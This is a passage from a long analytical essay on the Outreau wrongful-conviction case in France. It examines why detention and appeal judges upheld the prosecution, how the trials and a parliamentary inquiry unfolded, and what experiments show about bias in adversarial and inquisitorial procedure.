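The idea of a large group of abusers was not absurd in itself. In Angers, in western France, courts convicted sixty-two people, including some of the children's parents and grandparents, for the abuse of forty-five children that took place between 1999 and 2002. An investigator who rejected children's statements because they named so many adults, as the Outreau boys did, would have wrongly rejected those of the Angers children.

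The Angers and Outreau investigations differed in how they preserved what children said. The Angers investigating judge recorded every interview with a child. Éric Maréchal, who presided over the Angers trial, told the inquiry that the court had watched 38 of the judge's 40 recordings and 21 of the 43 made by the police, about forty hours in all. Jurors could therefore hear the questions as well as the answers. At the first Outreau trial, the court watched two recordings. Recording an interview does not prevent leading questions, but it lets others detect them. Two cases are too few to show how much this contributed to the verdicts.

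## Why detention and appeal judges did not stop the case, 2001–2004

Burgaud could not jail anyone on his own authority, and the suspects could appeal to judges in another town. Éric Dupond-Moretti, a defence lawyer, told parliament that sixty magistrates had seen the Outreau file and none had raised concerns. His figure is an advocate's and includes prosecutors, but even if only twenty had seen the file, their failure to raise concerns would need explaining.

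Twelve of the thirteen people whom the courts eventually cleared spent time in prison before the trial. Thierry Dausque was held for 39 months and Franck Lavier for 37. François Mourmand died in prison after fourteen months, without having been tried. The Assemblée nationale inquiry counted 363 requests for release from the twelve and Mourmand, although the breakdown in its report adds up to 323. Dominique Wiel alone made 129 requests after the investigation closed, and judges refused them all.

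### The custody judges

Maurice Marlière made most of the detention decisions as a liberty and custody judge (JLD), and Jocelyne Rubantel made some others. JLDs in Boulogne spent their mornings on the detention of migrants, because the Sangatte refugee camp was nearby. They then presided over fast-track criminal trials, and often reached the investigating judges' requests only in the evening. Several times Marlière got home at one or two in the morning and had a hearing at nine. Rubantel described deciding at one o'clock about a suspect exhausted by police custody, when nobody had eaten and everyone around her seemed to want it over. She thought the law should have let her decide the next day. The defence could already ask for time to prepare, though the suspect could then be jailed for up to four working days, but apparently nobody in the Outreau case did.

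A JLD called in this late could hardly read the whole file. Marlière also believed the law forbade him to discuss the facts with the suspect, and the prosecutor, Gérald Lesigne, shared this view. Yet under article 145 of the code, the JLD decides "au vu des éléments du dossier" (in the light of the file). Some JLDs in other courts set out the evidence in their orders, or made detention conditional on particular investigative steps. When deputies pressed Marlière, he conceded that his reading might be too narrow. The Boulogne court did not follow this reading consistently. In November 2002, the JLD refused Wiel a public hearing, partly because the arguments would inevitably touch on the substance of the case.

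The written records of these hearings run to four or five lines of standard wording. Sandrine Lavier's record also includes her statement that she had done nothing. She had no lawyer at that hearing or at the two later hearings that extended her detention. Rubantel handled requests for release on paper alone and first saw the people concerned on television during the trial.

The JLDs granted every extension of detention that the investigating judges requested, but a few times they decided against detention. In August 2001, a JLD freed Aurélie Grenon, who had confessed, against Burgaud's advice. In May 2002, Marlière freed Christian Godard, the baker's husband, because of facts in a brief of about twenty pages from Godard's lawyer. Marlière said that almost nobody else sent him a brief, apart from the Marécaux couple's lawyers.

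In February 2002 a JLD also refused to jail Karine Duchochois. Lesigne's deputy, Véronique Carré, who was then handling the case, had opposed Burgaud's request. The inquiry found no other disagreement between Burgaud and the prosecution during the investigation. Duchochois was the only person under formal investigation who denied everything and never went to prison, and the only one whose detention the prosecution had opposed, but the evidence against her may simply have looked thinner.

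### Denial as a ground for detention

Article 144 allowed detention only when nothing else could achieve one of several aims, such as protecting witnesses, preventing flight or ending an exceptional disturbance to public order. On 21 October 2002 Lesigne asked for Wiel to stay in prison. He argued that Wiel might put pressure on witnesses or collude with accomplices, because he kept denying his guilt despite the precise evidence against him. Two days later Cyril Lacombe, the new investigating judge, repeated this reasoning word for word in his request to the JLD. Marlière, who had both requests before him, extended the detention by six months.

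Judges rarely named the witnesses at risk or explained why a ban on contacting them would not be enough. In April 2002 the investigating chamber kept Roselyne Godard in prison, partly to stop her influencing the children and colluding with other alleged members of the ring. But the children were in foster care, supervised by social workers, and most of the alleged members, including her husband, were in prison. In November 2003 the chamber thought that Pierre Martel, a taxi driver, might put pressure on foster carers and social services, though he had never dealt with either.

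JLDs also inferred a risk of flight from the severity of the possible sentence and the suspect's "système de défense" (line of defence), which for Mourmand and Roselyne Godard was that they were innocent. Grenon faced the same sentence, but the chamber upheld her release in September 2001, citing her confession, age, clean record, and home with her parents, away from the estate. The younger Daniel Legrand was about the same age, also had no convictions and had never lived on the estate, but he denied the charges and stayed in prison. Some of the acquitted told the inquiry that Grenon's release had been presented to them as a reason to confess.

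Suppose that 60 percent of guilty suspects deny such charges, and 95 percent of innocent ones do:

likelihood ratio = P(denial | guilty) / P(denial | innocent) = 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63

In that case, a denial slightly lowers the odds of guilt. The judges were assessing the risk of flight rather than guilt, but a guilty man facing a long sentence has a reason to flee whether or not he has confessed. If courts free suspects who confess and hold those who deny, on these figures they hold 95 of every 100 innocent suspects and only 60 of every 100 guilty ones.

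In May and June 2002, detention judges kept Franck Lavier and Mourmand in prison partly on the grounds that press coverage had aggravated the disturbance to public order. Much of that coverage concerned the murder that Legrand had invented, and judges were still holding it against other people months after he withdrew the story.

### The investigating chamber in Douai

Didier Beauvais presided over the investigating chamber in Douai, which heard the appeals. He and four other judges, one of whom split her or his time with another chamber, issued more than 2,600 rulings a year. The equivalent court in Versailles had six full-time judges for about 2,000. The Douai judges sat three times a week and heard about 25 cases between nine in the morning and two or three in the afternoon, or one every 12 to 14 minutes. Each judge had two or three days at best to prepare about eight files before a hearing.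 When the Marécaux couple appealed against their detention, the chamber had ten days to rule, and Beauvais had about 48 hours with the file, which already filled seven or eight volumes. He and Odile Marécaux's lawyer had to read it at the same time, swapping volumes in a shared office.

Lawyers could file written arguments, and did so in just over half of the detention appeals during the investigation. At the hearing, the law limited them to "summary observations", and Philippe Lescène, Sandrine Lavier's lawyer, complained that the judges soon cut even these short. Hearings were closed to the public partly by the defence's own choice, since the defence could ask for an open one. Nobody did so during the investigation. Alain Marécaux asked twice afterwards, and the chamber agreed both times.

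The justice ministry had no figures on how often such chambers overturned a decision. The Assemblée nationale inquiry found that, for seven of the Outreau suspects, the Douai judges had upheld 60 of 67 detention decisions (about 90 percent) between May 2001 and April 2003. One of the seven was Myriam Badaoui, who was guilty, so some of those rulings were surely right.

Lawyers lodged only eleven appeals against the refusal of investigative steps, and Beauvais used his power to stop six before his colleagues saw them. Three of the six were inadmissible. In the other three, he effectively endorsed the refusal, including the refusal to hold a face-to-face hearing between Alain Marécaux and the younger Legrand. He told parliament that he had stopped only one appeal for reasons other than admissibility.

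The full chamber was not much more open to these requests. Thierry Dausque had faced his three accusers without a lawyer, and in June 2002 his new lawyer, Caroline Matrat-Maenhout, asked for another confrontation. Burgaud refused, and in October so did the chamber, reasoning that Dausque had persisted in his denials and had been perfectly able to answer the accusations. The judges thus took his denials as evidence that he had not needed a lawyer, although other rulings had treated denials as a reason for detention.

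Aude Lefebvre, one of the Douai judges, said that she and her colleagues never took an earlier decision for granted unless the file was at the same stage, and that even then they discussed it again. She thought the justice system had worked well. But her colleague Brigitte Roussel acknowledged that the April 2002 ruling on Roselyne Godard reused the reasons of an earlier one. Another colleague, Sylvie Karas, said she would read a fellow judge's decision, look up the parts of the file it cited, and see no need to go further if she agreed. This would catch misquoted evidence but miss anything the judge had left out, and in cases of tunnel vision the most important evidence often goes uncited.

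A change of judges could matter a great deal. On 13 August 2002 a differently composed panel freed Roselyne Godard on condition that she lived with her brother. Four months earlier, the chamber had not checked whether he could take her in. The change of judges may not fully explain her release, because Burgaud had announced the end of his investigation on 7 August, which weakened the case for holding her. But Wiel stayed in prison even after the investigation ended. In February 2003 the chamber took no account of his sister's offer to house him near Paris.

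The chamber also freed Odile Marécaux in June 2002, against the prosecution's wishes, and her husband in October 2003, when his health was failing. These judges were therefore capable of disagreeing with those below them, at least about detention. Eight of those later acquitted still remained in prison for all 21 months between the end of Burgaud's investigation and the first trial, while hardly anything new entered the file.

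### The successor and the copied indictment

Lacombe officially became the investigating judge on 3 September 2002. French courts had no organised handover, and he said that he and Burgaud had met beforehand but spoken little about Outreau. On 4 September he rejected a long list of requests from Hubert Delarue, Alain Marécaux's lawyer.

Delarue wanted investigators to show the children photographs of everyone the children or the adults had specifically accused, whether or not Burgaud had charged them. He asked for pictures of Marécaux as he had looked between 1997 and 2000. He also wanted the diaries Marécaux had kept for his work as a bailiff, to show that Marécaux had dealt with Badaoui's family in 1995 and 1996, not in 1998 as she claimed. Lacombe called the request for new pictures of Marécaux a delaying tactic. He thought someone had probably thrown the diaries away, so he saw no need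 to search for them.

Delarue's last request was for testimony from Franck Devulder, a French police officer who had worked on the Belgian side of the case. Lacombe answered that it would add nothing to the file. Although he had been in the post for only one day and the file ran to thousands of pages, his order shows that he knew of the Belgian police note about the French investigators' doubts.

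On 13 March 2003 Lacombe signed the indictment, a 93-page order sending seventeen people to the assize court. Its text was almost identical to the submission Lesigne had signed a week earlier. Lesigne had written that one suspect showed a "volonté de nomination" (desire for nomination), presumably meaning "domination", and Lacombe's order repeated the slip. Both documents also accused Franck Lavier of crimes against several children between September 1998 and May 2000, including his son, who was not born until August 2000.

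The inquiry doubted that anyone could have written 93 pages in under a week. But Lacombe had had nearly the whole text since December, because Lesigne's March submission differed from an earlier version by a single sentence. He so had almost three months to notice that one of the alleged victims had not been born at the time of the alleged abuse. He told deputies that he had adopted the prosecutor's analysis in full wherever he agreed with it, and denied that this was copying and pasting. Odile Mondineu-Hederer, who presided over the appeal trial, estimated that investigating judges copied the prosecutor's submission in 95 percent of cases. If she is right, Lacombe was following normal practice, and the second opinion on the evidence that the law provides for usually added little to the prosecutor's.

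Lacombe did disagree with Lesigne on one point. Lesigne wanted to drop the sexual abuse charges against Odile Marécaux, but Lacombe sent her for trial over two of the four boys. Lesigne appealed. His superiors in Douai then argued that she should stand trial over all four, but the investigating chamber upheld Lacombe's decision.

### Why the reviewers agreed

The Douai judges blamed their workload. Jean-Olivier Viout, a chief prosecutor, supported them, telling the inquiry that three judges in Lyon had issued 1,741 rulings in a year and could not re-examine a file the size of Outreau's each time it came back to them. An official working group also cited the volume of cases before these courts in its interim conclusions, published by Vie publique. Overwork explains superficial reading well, but it is a weaker explanation for why judges who had not had time to read the file usually chose detention.

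Another explanation is that the law required these judges to rule on detention, not guilt. Martel remembered going to his first hearing in Douai full of hope, and later concluding that the judges were not there to find out what had happened.

Neither explanation accounts for the chamber's most important decision, its ruling after Lacombe's order on whether the evidence justified a trial. The judges held a public hearing on 4 June 2003 and nearly four weeks later, on 1 July, sent all seventeen people to trial. Someone had evidently read the indictment carefully, because the chamber corrected the mistake about Lavier's son. But the chamber only needed to find enough evidence for a jury to consider, and Dupond-Moretti complained that chambers routinely send doubtful cases to trial in this way. Judges could therefore rely on both the investigating judge's earlier work and the jury's later verdict.

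Guy Canivet, then France's most senior judge, thought that a detention decision made in this way ultimately belonged to nobody. The prosecutor asks for it, the investigating judge requests it, the JLD orders it and the chamber reviews it, and each relies on the others. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that five reviewers examine a flawed case independently, and that each has a 50 percent chance of seeing the error. The probability that all five miss it is:

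0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

Now suppose that only the first reviewer always examines the case. Each of the other four does so one time in ten and otherwise signs what is already there. Each of them then has a 5 percent chance of catching the error and a 95 percent chance of missing it:

0.5 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.41

The file carries five signatures in both cases, but the risk of a shared mistake has gone from 3 percent to 41.

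Deference of this kind still would not explain sixty failures. With fifty-nine deferential reviewers after the first, the probability that all of them miss the error falls to about 2 percent, because even occasional checks add up. Not all sixty had the whole file, which weakens the comparison. But the calculation also assumes that each reviewer who checks has an independent chance of noticing the error, and at Outreau they were all looking at a file that one judge had compiled. If such a file would mislead every reader in three cases out of ten, the risk of a unanimous mistake is at least 30 percent, however many people read it.

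The group hearings and the missing questions made the Outreau file misleading. A careful judge in Douai would have found three matching accusations against a suspect and no record of how they came to match. But the file also contained the Belgian note and, from July 2002, the police report that found no organised ring. The judges' reliance on the same file therefore explains the early detention decisions much better than the later ones.

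Some lawyers put more weight on professional loyalty. Lescène said that investigating chambers generally stood by their investigating judges and covered for them. Belonging to the same profession may well make disagreement harder. But Geneviève Giudicelli-Delage, a law professor, told the inquiry that reviewing judges in other European countries also approve almost everything that prosecutors or police ask for, even where the judges belong to a separate profession. She attributed this to mutual trust, similar training and the reviewer always knowing the case less well. If she is right, putting French judges and prosecutors in separate professions would remove only part of the problem.

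Gilles Straehli gave the judges' best defence. He presided over the investigating chamber in Nancy, not the one in Douai, and according to Vie publique he sat on the justice ministry's working group on Outreau. He told the inquiry that judges like him had never thought parliament expected them to systematically contradict investigating judges and JLDs. This is a fair reading of the law, because the government that created the JLD in 2000 had promised a rigorous examination by an impartial second judge, and an impartial judge cannot be expected to oppose every request.

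Opposing arguments had to come from the defence, and at Outreau their quality depended heavily on the suspect's lawyer. Four suspects accounted for about 80 percent of the admissible requests for investigative steps. The state paid a legal-aid lawyer 42 euros for a detention hearing. Mourmand came before the Douai chamber eight times, and no lawyer appeared for him at any of the hearings.

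## The Outreau trials and what open challenge revealed, 2004–2005

When seventeen people went on trial at Saint-Omer in May 2004, each had to have a defence lawyer, as in any French assize court. Some of them had earlier faced their accusers or the custody judge without one. The decision also passed to new people, three professional judges and nine jurors who would vote together. The jurors had not read the file that had persuaded so many magistrates, so they relied on what was said in court. Lawyers on both sides could question witnesses directly, which defence lawyers had been able to do only since the law of June 2000.

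### Saint-Omer

On 18 May, Myriam Badaoui told the court that thirteen of the accused had done nothing and that she had lied about them. She retracted this later in the trial. On 2 July, the court acquitted seven people: David Brunet, Karine Duchochois, Christian and Roselyne Godard, the older Daniel Legrand, Odile Marécaux and Pierre Martel. It convicted the other ten. Badaoui's husband received twenty years, Badaoui fifteen, David Delplanque six and Aurélie Grenon four. None of these four appealed.

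Houillon attributed the collapse of the prosecution's case to retractions by two of the guilty. Yet Grenon had already withdrawn her accusation against Martel in 2002, and Burgaud had kept questioning her until she made it again. At Saint-Omer, jurors, journalists and the lawyers of all the accused heard the retractions as they happened, so nobody could get them reversed in an office and record only the final answer.

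A witness who reverses herself twice is no more reliable when she clears people than when she accuses them. Jurors did not have to believe Badaoui's retraction, however, to see what it did to her accusation. In the earlier invented example, three accusers, two of whom had listened to the first, raised the probability of guilt from 20 to 69 percent. If the first accuser's word no longer separates the guilty from the innocent, her likelihood ratio drops from four to one, while the others' stay at 1.5:

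1/4 × 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 0.56

The probability falls to 36 percent, far too low to convict anyone.

The court nevertheless convicted six innocent people: Thierry Dausque, Franck and Sandrine Lavier, the younger Daniel Legrand, Alain Marécaux and Dominique Wiel. Each conviction needed at least eight of the twelve votes, so at least five of the nine jurors must have supported it. The jurors had heard the main accuser call herself a liar and had heard the defence. Wiel received the heaviest of the six sentences, seven years. That is light for the crimes alleged and may mean that some who voted to convict had doubts.

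Assize courts did not have to give written reasons at the time, so it is hard to tell how the court decided whom to convict. The adult accusers had named the two Legrands together, but the court acquitted the father and convicted the son. The son's invented story about a murder may have counted against him.

Open challenge at the Saint-Omer trial therefore cleared seven of thirteen innocent people. This was a much better result than that of the investigating chamber, which had sent all thirteen for trial, but a poor one for the stage that is supposed to settle guilt. In *More Problems with Criminal Trials*, Dan Simon (2012) described a prevailing belief among American lawyers that trials are very good at telling the guilty from the innocent, and a growing challenge to that belief. The Saint-Omer verdicts give the challenge some support, though in a French trial, unlike an American one, the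 presiding judge leads the questioning after studying the investigator's file.

### Paris

The six could appeal only because the law of June 2000 had created appeals against assize verdicts. Their second trial took place in Paris in November 2005, before three judges and twelve jurors. A conviction now needed ten of the fifteen votes.

The Paris court heard François-Xavier Masson, the police commissioner, whom nobody had called at Saint-Omer. His report rejecting the idea of an organised ring had been in the file throughout both trials. But in a court that works mainly on oral evidence, jurors may never learn of a conclusion in a file of thousands of pages unless someone testifies about it. Contested hearings test only the evidence that a party or the presiding judge thinks to bring, as Masson's absence from the first trial shows.

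On 18 November Badaoui said that the six had done nothing and she had lied. Her husband supported her account. Two of the children also said they had lied earlier, and the psychologists' evidence again held up poorly under questioning. The prosecutor then asked the court to acquit everyone. The defence lawyers gave up their closing speeches and asked for a minute's silence for Mourmand, who had died in prison. Yves Bot, the chief prosecutor of the Paris appeal court, came to express his regrets before the court had voted, and some magistrates later criticised him for this. On 1 December the court acquitted all six. According to Houillon, twelve of the thirteen had by then spent nearly twenty-six years in prison between them, an average of more than two years each.

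By the last day of the Paris trial, the prosecution had sided with the defence, leaving little to contest. No one can know what either jury would have decided if Badaoui had maintained her accusations. The Canadian cases suggest that they might have convicted, since juries there convicted Morin and Sophonow after hard-fought trials in which important witnesses did not retract their testimony. At Outreau, open hearings seem to have made it easier for accusers to retract and much harder for anyone to ignore their retractions. That is a real advantage over the investigation, but it depends on false witnesses being willing to retract.

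### Rennes and the children's testimony

The younger Legrand had to stand trial again because the Paris acquittal covered only the acts he was accused of committing as an adult. The accusations about the period before he turned eighteen fell to a juvenile assize court, which tried him in Rennes in 2015. Some of the brothers who had accused him, by then adults, took part as civil parties. Burgaud testified and again denied any wrongdoing. The prosecutor asked for an acquittal, and the court acquitted Legrand on 5 June.

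Some people dispute that the trials treated the children fairly. The Saint-Omer court recognised twelve children as victims, and one of the brothers has said publicly that he is still convinced some of the acquitted were guilty. In 2023 he called for a boycott of a television series about the case because it presented the adults as its first victims. A 2012 documentary argued that defence lawyers had manipulated the press and that the children's words had been stifled. Éric Maurel, the Saint-Omer prosecutor at the time of the trial, told justice ministry inspectors that defence lawyers had harassed the children with questions as part of a strategy, despite the presiding judge's attempts to restore calm. He recalled them questioning one child of about ten for several hours.

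Maurel spoke for the side that lost, but his complaint deserves weight because hard questioning can make witnesses abandon true testimony as well as false. In a 2003 experiment by Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne, cross-examination led most five- and six-year-olds to change at least one of their earlier answers, whether or not the answer had been right. A change in a child's account under such questioning is therefore weak evidence that the child had invented anything.

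The critics' argument is weaker when it moves from the treatment of the children to the guilt of particular adults. The twelve children's status as victims does not establish who abused them, and four adults stand convicted. Besides the children's withdrawn accusations, the case for the acquitted rested on alibis such as Martel's, the lack of any trace of money from the alleged ring, and the fact that adult accusers had confirmed a murder Legrand made up. Critics also point out that the number of people convicted of rape in France fell by about 40 percent over roughly the next decade. If Outreau made magistrates afraid to believe children, that would be a serious harm, but courts also try many rapes as lesser offences, and the fall alone cannot show which cause mattered most.

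### Fuller's argument

In 1958 the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller co-wrote a report on lawyers' professional responsibility for a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the country's law schools. Its well-known argument for opposing advocates does not depend on anyone being dishonest or lazy.

Fuller first considered someone who must decide a dispute without advocates. Like an investigating judge, this person needs a provisional theory to know which questions to ask.

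He next argued that the provisional theory hardens into a conclusion without the decider noticing, because evidence that fits it makes a strong impression and evidence against it gets only divided attention. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) describe a mechanism that would produce this. People faced with many uncertain and conflicting cues settle on the conclusion that best fits the cues together. As that conclusion emerges, it makes supporting cues look stronger and opposing ones weaker. Simon and Read stress that this process usually serves people well. It goes wrong when something in the starting material is false or carries too much weight, as an accusation does when three people appear to have made it independently.

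Fuller then claimed that two advocates, each with a reason to argue for one reading, keep the decider from settling on either before examining the details. For this to work, both advocates must know the evidence and have time to present it, and the decider must not have settled on an answer beforehand. The rushed detention hearings at Boulogne usually had a lawyer on each side, but they did little to keep the decider's mind open.

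Finally, Fuller thought adversary presentation seemed the only effective remedy. This is the weakest part of the argument, because nothing in the earlier premises rules out other ways of keeping a second interpretation under consideration, such as an appointed devil's advocate, and Fuller relied on experience of practice rather than a comparison. Markus, in *A Theory of Trial Advocacy*, reached a similar position by different reasoning. He argued that an inquisitorial tribunal fails once it starts to prefer an answer, and that people seem to have weaker motives to do well in a neutral inquiry than in a contest. Markus was an Ohio appeal judge who also chaired a national institute for training trial lawyers, so he knew advocacy well and had reason to think highly of it.

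### A biased decider and two presenters

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested Fuller's claim about suspension in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). Their participants judged a simulated assault case. The researchers first gave some of them similar cases that all pointed towards guilt, so that they would expect guilt again. Some participants then heard the evidence from two presenters, one for each side, while others heard the same evidence from a single presenter. Participants who expected guilt leaned less towards it when they heard two opposing presenters than when they heard one.

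The experiment is good evidence for a narrow claim. All the participants only listened, whereas an investigating judge chooses the questions, so it did not compare a contested trial with a French investigation. The participants had also formed their bias very recently and without effort, while Burgaud had spent more than a year on his theory and had put people in prison because of it. In the Outreau case, the participants most resemble the jurors at Saint-Omer, who arrived after years of press coverage and then heard two sides.

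### Investigators who take a side

An advocate who helps a listener stay open-minded may be a bad investigator. O'Sullivan (2008), in *The Legal System's Structure and Objectivity*, reported that Simon, Douglas Stenstrom and Stephen Read gave 300 people of varied ages and backgrounds a fictitious case of a university student accused of cheating. The researchers randomly assigned them to investigate for the accusing side, for the student, or for the judge and both parties, and told them to be fair. All reviewed evidence for and against the accusation. Those working for the accusing side were considerably more likely to think the student guilty, those working for the student leaned the other way, and the neutral investigators fell in between.

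The partisans also distrusted the investigator on the other side and expected to be distrusted in return. Simon, Ahn and colleagues found both tendencies in two later experiments, reported in *The Adversarial Mindset* (2020).

The result seems to favour a neutral investigator, but a middle position may still be wrong. Opposite biases may do little harm if a third person hears both sides and can discount them. At Outreau, no investigator worked for the defence.

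Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, asked whether people can drop such a bias once it no longer serves them. They told 149 students in Bonn to act as interns for either the prosecution or the defence in a case of theft from a company safe, with six pieces of evidence on each side. The students spent twenty minutes outlining a speech for their side. They then had to predict how a real German court had decided the case, and earned five euros if they were right. The court had agreed to judge the invented case, and three of its four judges would have convicted.

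Students from the prosecution side predicted a conviction 14 percentage points more often than those from the defence side, and put the probability of guilt 16 points higher on average. Both groups had read the same file and now had a small financial incentive to be accurate. The bias persisted in a second experiment with larger rewards. Engel and Glöckner had students rate similar evidence before and after, and attributed the gap mainly to students playing down evidence that conflicted with their side. The first experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show which side's judgments had shifted more.

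The bias also forms quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found that law students showed it within forty minutes of being assigned a side in a classroom argument. It did not shrink when they were reminded that prediction calls for more neutrality than advocacy.

In *Role-induced bias in criminal prosecutions*, Egli Anthonioz, Schweizer and colleagues (2018) asked 284 Swiss students to imagine themselves as prosecutor, defence lawyer or examining judge, a role close to the French investigating judge, in a bag-snatching case. They instructed both the prosecutors and the examining judges to look for incriminating and exculpatory circumstances with equal care. After giving a first verdict, each student chose three further lines of inquiry from six, half of them likely to help convict the suspect and half likely to help clear him, and then gave a second verdict.

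| Role | Guilty at first | Guilty at the end | Leads likely to incriminate | Chose to look for other suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 50% | 42% | 45% | 60% |
| Examining judge | 43% | 34% | 41% | 68% |
| Defence lawyer | 39% | 25% | 38% | 68% |

The order is what one would expect, but the evidence is weak. Only the final verdicts differed significantly between roles, and that difference was no longer significant when Egli Anthonioz and colleagues accounted for the students' sex, the university and the severity of the crime. The odds of a guilty verdict from a prosecutor were 1.44 times those from an examining judge, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 2.63, so the true difference could be large or even in the opposite direction. Students also dropped out at different rates in the three roles.

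Students' first verdicts predicted their choice of leads better than their roles did. Those who first thought the suspect innocent chose fewer incriminating leads. This fits Fuller's point about the provisional theory and gives reason to doubt that the title of judge will keep an investigator neutral.

### How opponents distort the facts

Lind, Thibaut and Walker also studied how parties gather facts before a hearing. In an experiment reported in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), they controlled how many of the facts uncovered by a participant were favourable to the client. Advocates for the side with the worse facts searched harder, so the decision-maker could receive a more evenly balanced picture than the facts justified.

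Whether it is a fault for the defence to search harder when the facts look bad depends on why they look bad. In the Outreau file, they looked bad for the defence because one investigator had chosen the photographs and the questions, and a harder search by the defence would have given a more accurate picture. If the client were guilty and the file had been properly gathered, the same effort would mislead the court.

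Experts can also favor one side. The Augusta Free Press reported a study in which forensic evaluators scored people on tests where experts usually agree to within a few points. The scores differed systematically according to the side the evaluators thought they were working for, though not every evaluator showed the bias. Daniel Murrie, one of the researchers, worried that the adversarial process was distorting the evidence it was supposed to clarify. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, extends the concern to lawyers' interpretations of evidence, beliefs and judgments. French courts appoint their own experts partly to avoid this bias, but at Outreau the court's experts shared the investigating judge's assumptions.

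Some defence lawyers do little to challenge the prosecution. A study summarised by National Affairs used the logs of digital evidence platforms in four Texas counties to check whether defence lawyers in serious criminal cases had opened the evidence that prosecutors disclosed to them between 2018 and 2020. A substantial number never did, though a few of them may have seen the material some other way. The rate varied with the county, the seriousness of the charge and the lawyer's experience.

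## The parliamentary inquiry and the law of 2007

On 1 December 2005, the day the Paris court acquitted the last six defendants, the justice minister told the judicial inspectorate to find out whether any magistrate had committed a disciplinary offence. Six days later the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, voted unanimously to hold its own inquiry. The inquiry's thirty members came from four parties. The chair, André Vallini, was a Socialist, and the rapporteur, Philippe Houillon, belonged to the governing party.

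Between January and April 2006 the members heard 221 people over more than 200 hours. Houillon and most of his colleagues were at first wary of opening the hearings to the press, partly because they feared destabilising the courts. They eventually held 170 hours of open hearings and 30 hours of closed ones, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan de session 2005/2006*.

Fabrice Burgaud asked to testify in public. On 8 February the main television channels broadcast part of his hearing live, and about five million people watched. The people he had sent to prison sat in the room, with his agreement. He could have lawyers with him, provided they kept silent. Houillon later regretted that other, equally important hearings had not received the same coverage. The inquiry went on to reject the explanation that one young judge had caused the disaster, but viewers who saw only Burgaud could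 easily have reached that conclusion.

### The magistrates' objection

One magistrates' organisation, several groups of judges and some individuals protested that parliament was infringing on judicial independence. They said Houillon had no right to question magistrates about their work on the case.

Houillon replied that the separation of powers, as Montesquieu understood it, means that the powers limit one another. French courts judge in the name of the people, so the people's representatives may ask why a court failed. The law bars parliamentary inquiries only while a prosecution is under way, and the Outreau prosecution was over. The Conseil supérieur de la magistrature, the council that disciplines magistrates, had approved the inquiry in principle before the hearings began. Judges could also refuse to reveal their deliberations.

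These are good answers to the question of whether parliament could hold the inquiry. They are weaker answers to the concern that other judges might now expect to defend unpopular decisions on television. But the judges at Outreau had already worked under public pressure, which at that time favoured detention.

### The discipline cases

The inspectorate was much more lenient with Burgaud than the deputies were. Raoult thought its finding in Burgaud's favour looked like a profession protecting its own. Burgaud had declined to attend a second interview with the inspectors because they would not let him bring a lawyer.

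The minister nevertheless referred Burgaud and the prosecutor, Gérald Lesigne, to the disciplinary council. In June 2004, days before the Saint-Omer verdicts, Remiller had asked in *Question écrite n° 42896* what penalties the investigating judge might face. The minister replied in July 2006, announcing the two referrals. The council reprimanded Burgaud in 2009, and Lesigne received no penalty.

The inspectors and the deputies may have disagreed less than it seems, because the inspectors were looking for professional misconduct and the deputies for anything that had let the error go uncorrected. Burgaud's group confrontations, for example, were lawful, and the investigating chamber had upheld his refusal to hold separate ones. A council can hardly punish a judge severely for a method that his superiors approved. Discipline is therefore a poor safeguard against tunnel vision, since people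 who have it usually follow the rules and believe they are right.

### What the inquiry proposed

The report became public on 13 June 2006, according to the Assemblée nationale's *L'Assemblée au cœur des débats de société*. Houillon concluded that neither one man nor the courts alone had caused the failures, and he thought they would have been failures even if the verdicts had been different. That is a sound way to judge an investigation, because a bad method sometimes leads to the conviction of a guilty person, and nobody then has much reason to examine it.

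The members unanimously approved eighty proposals, though the Socialists recorded their own preferences on several. The most ambitious proposal would have replaced the lone investigating judge with a panel of three: a magistrate with at least seven years' experience as its leader, another judge, and a recent graduate of the magistrates' school. Houillon preferred this to a minimum age for the job. He pointed out that one of the two investigating judges in the Angers case, whose work the inquiry admired, had been almost the same age as Burgaud.

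The panel would also have decided on detention, replacing the liberty and custody judge (JLD). Houillon argued that the JLD approved most requests because he did not know the file, so the decision should go to judges who did. The Socialists objected that nobody could decide objectively whether to detain a person they had placed under investigation themselves. They wanted to keep the JLD but make the post full-time, as it already was in Paris.

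On tunnel vision, the Socialists had the better argument. A panel would have known the file well, but it would also have helped build the theory the file rested on. One deputy, François Vannson, suggested a compromise in which the president of the court would join the panel for detention hearings and have the casting vote. In the end, parliament kept the JLD.

In *La loi du 5 mars 2007 et l'instruction préparatoire*, Christian Guéry, a senior investigating judge in Nice, traced the law first to the report of a working group under the chief prosecutor Jean-Olivier Viout, and then to the parliamentary inquiry. The government's bill grouped investigating judges in larger centres. Deputies added the panels by amendment on 19 December 2006, according to a table from the Assemblée nationale. Parliament adopted the final text on 22 February 2007. In *Question écrite n° 122544*, Chassaigne complained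 that nobody had consulted the magistrates' unions.

### Recordings and separate confrontations

At Outreau, nobody could establish whether Burgaud had suggested the name Daniel Legrand to Myriam Badaoui, because he had dictated the only record. Houillon therefore wanted the police to film every interview in custody, whatever the offence, and courts to annul the procedure if the police did not. He also wanted at least a sound recording of everything said in the investigating judge's office. Burgaud told the inquiry that recording would be difficult in practice, but agreed that it would at least show what had happened.

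The police unions were divided. Chantal Pons-Mesouaki, who spoke for one of them, opposed filming under existing conditions. She said that officers almost have to translate what suspects say so that magistrates can understand it, and that a written record faithful to the tape would be unreadable. Her objection is also a strong reason to record interviews, because if an officer rewrites an answer, a judge needs some way to check what the suspect originally said.

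Since June 2008 the police have had to film their questioning of suspects held for the most serious crimes. Investigating judges have also had to film their questioning of suspects in these cases, including confrontations. In 2012 the Constitutional Council struck down the exceptions Parliament had made for organised crime and terrorism. The law also ended the rule that let child victims refuse to be filmed, which officers at Outreau had cited to explain most of the missing recordings.

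These rules would have covered Burgaud's interviews with Badaoui, Aurélie Grenon and David Delplanque, because all three were suspects. But the parties can have a recording played only if they dispute the written record, so a lawyer who was not in the room must first find something suspicious in it. Badaoui's unbroken answer of 33 lines would probably have been suspicious enough. The law does not cover conversations in foster homes, where the boys' accounts had begun to change before any police officer questioned them.

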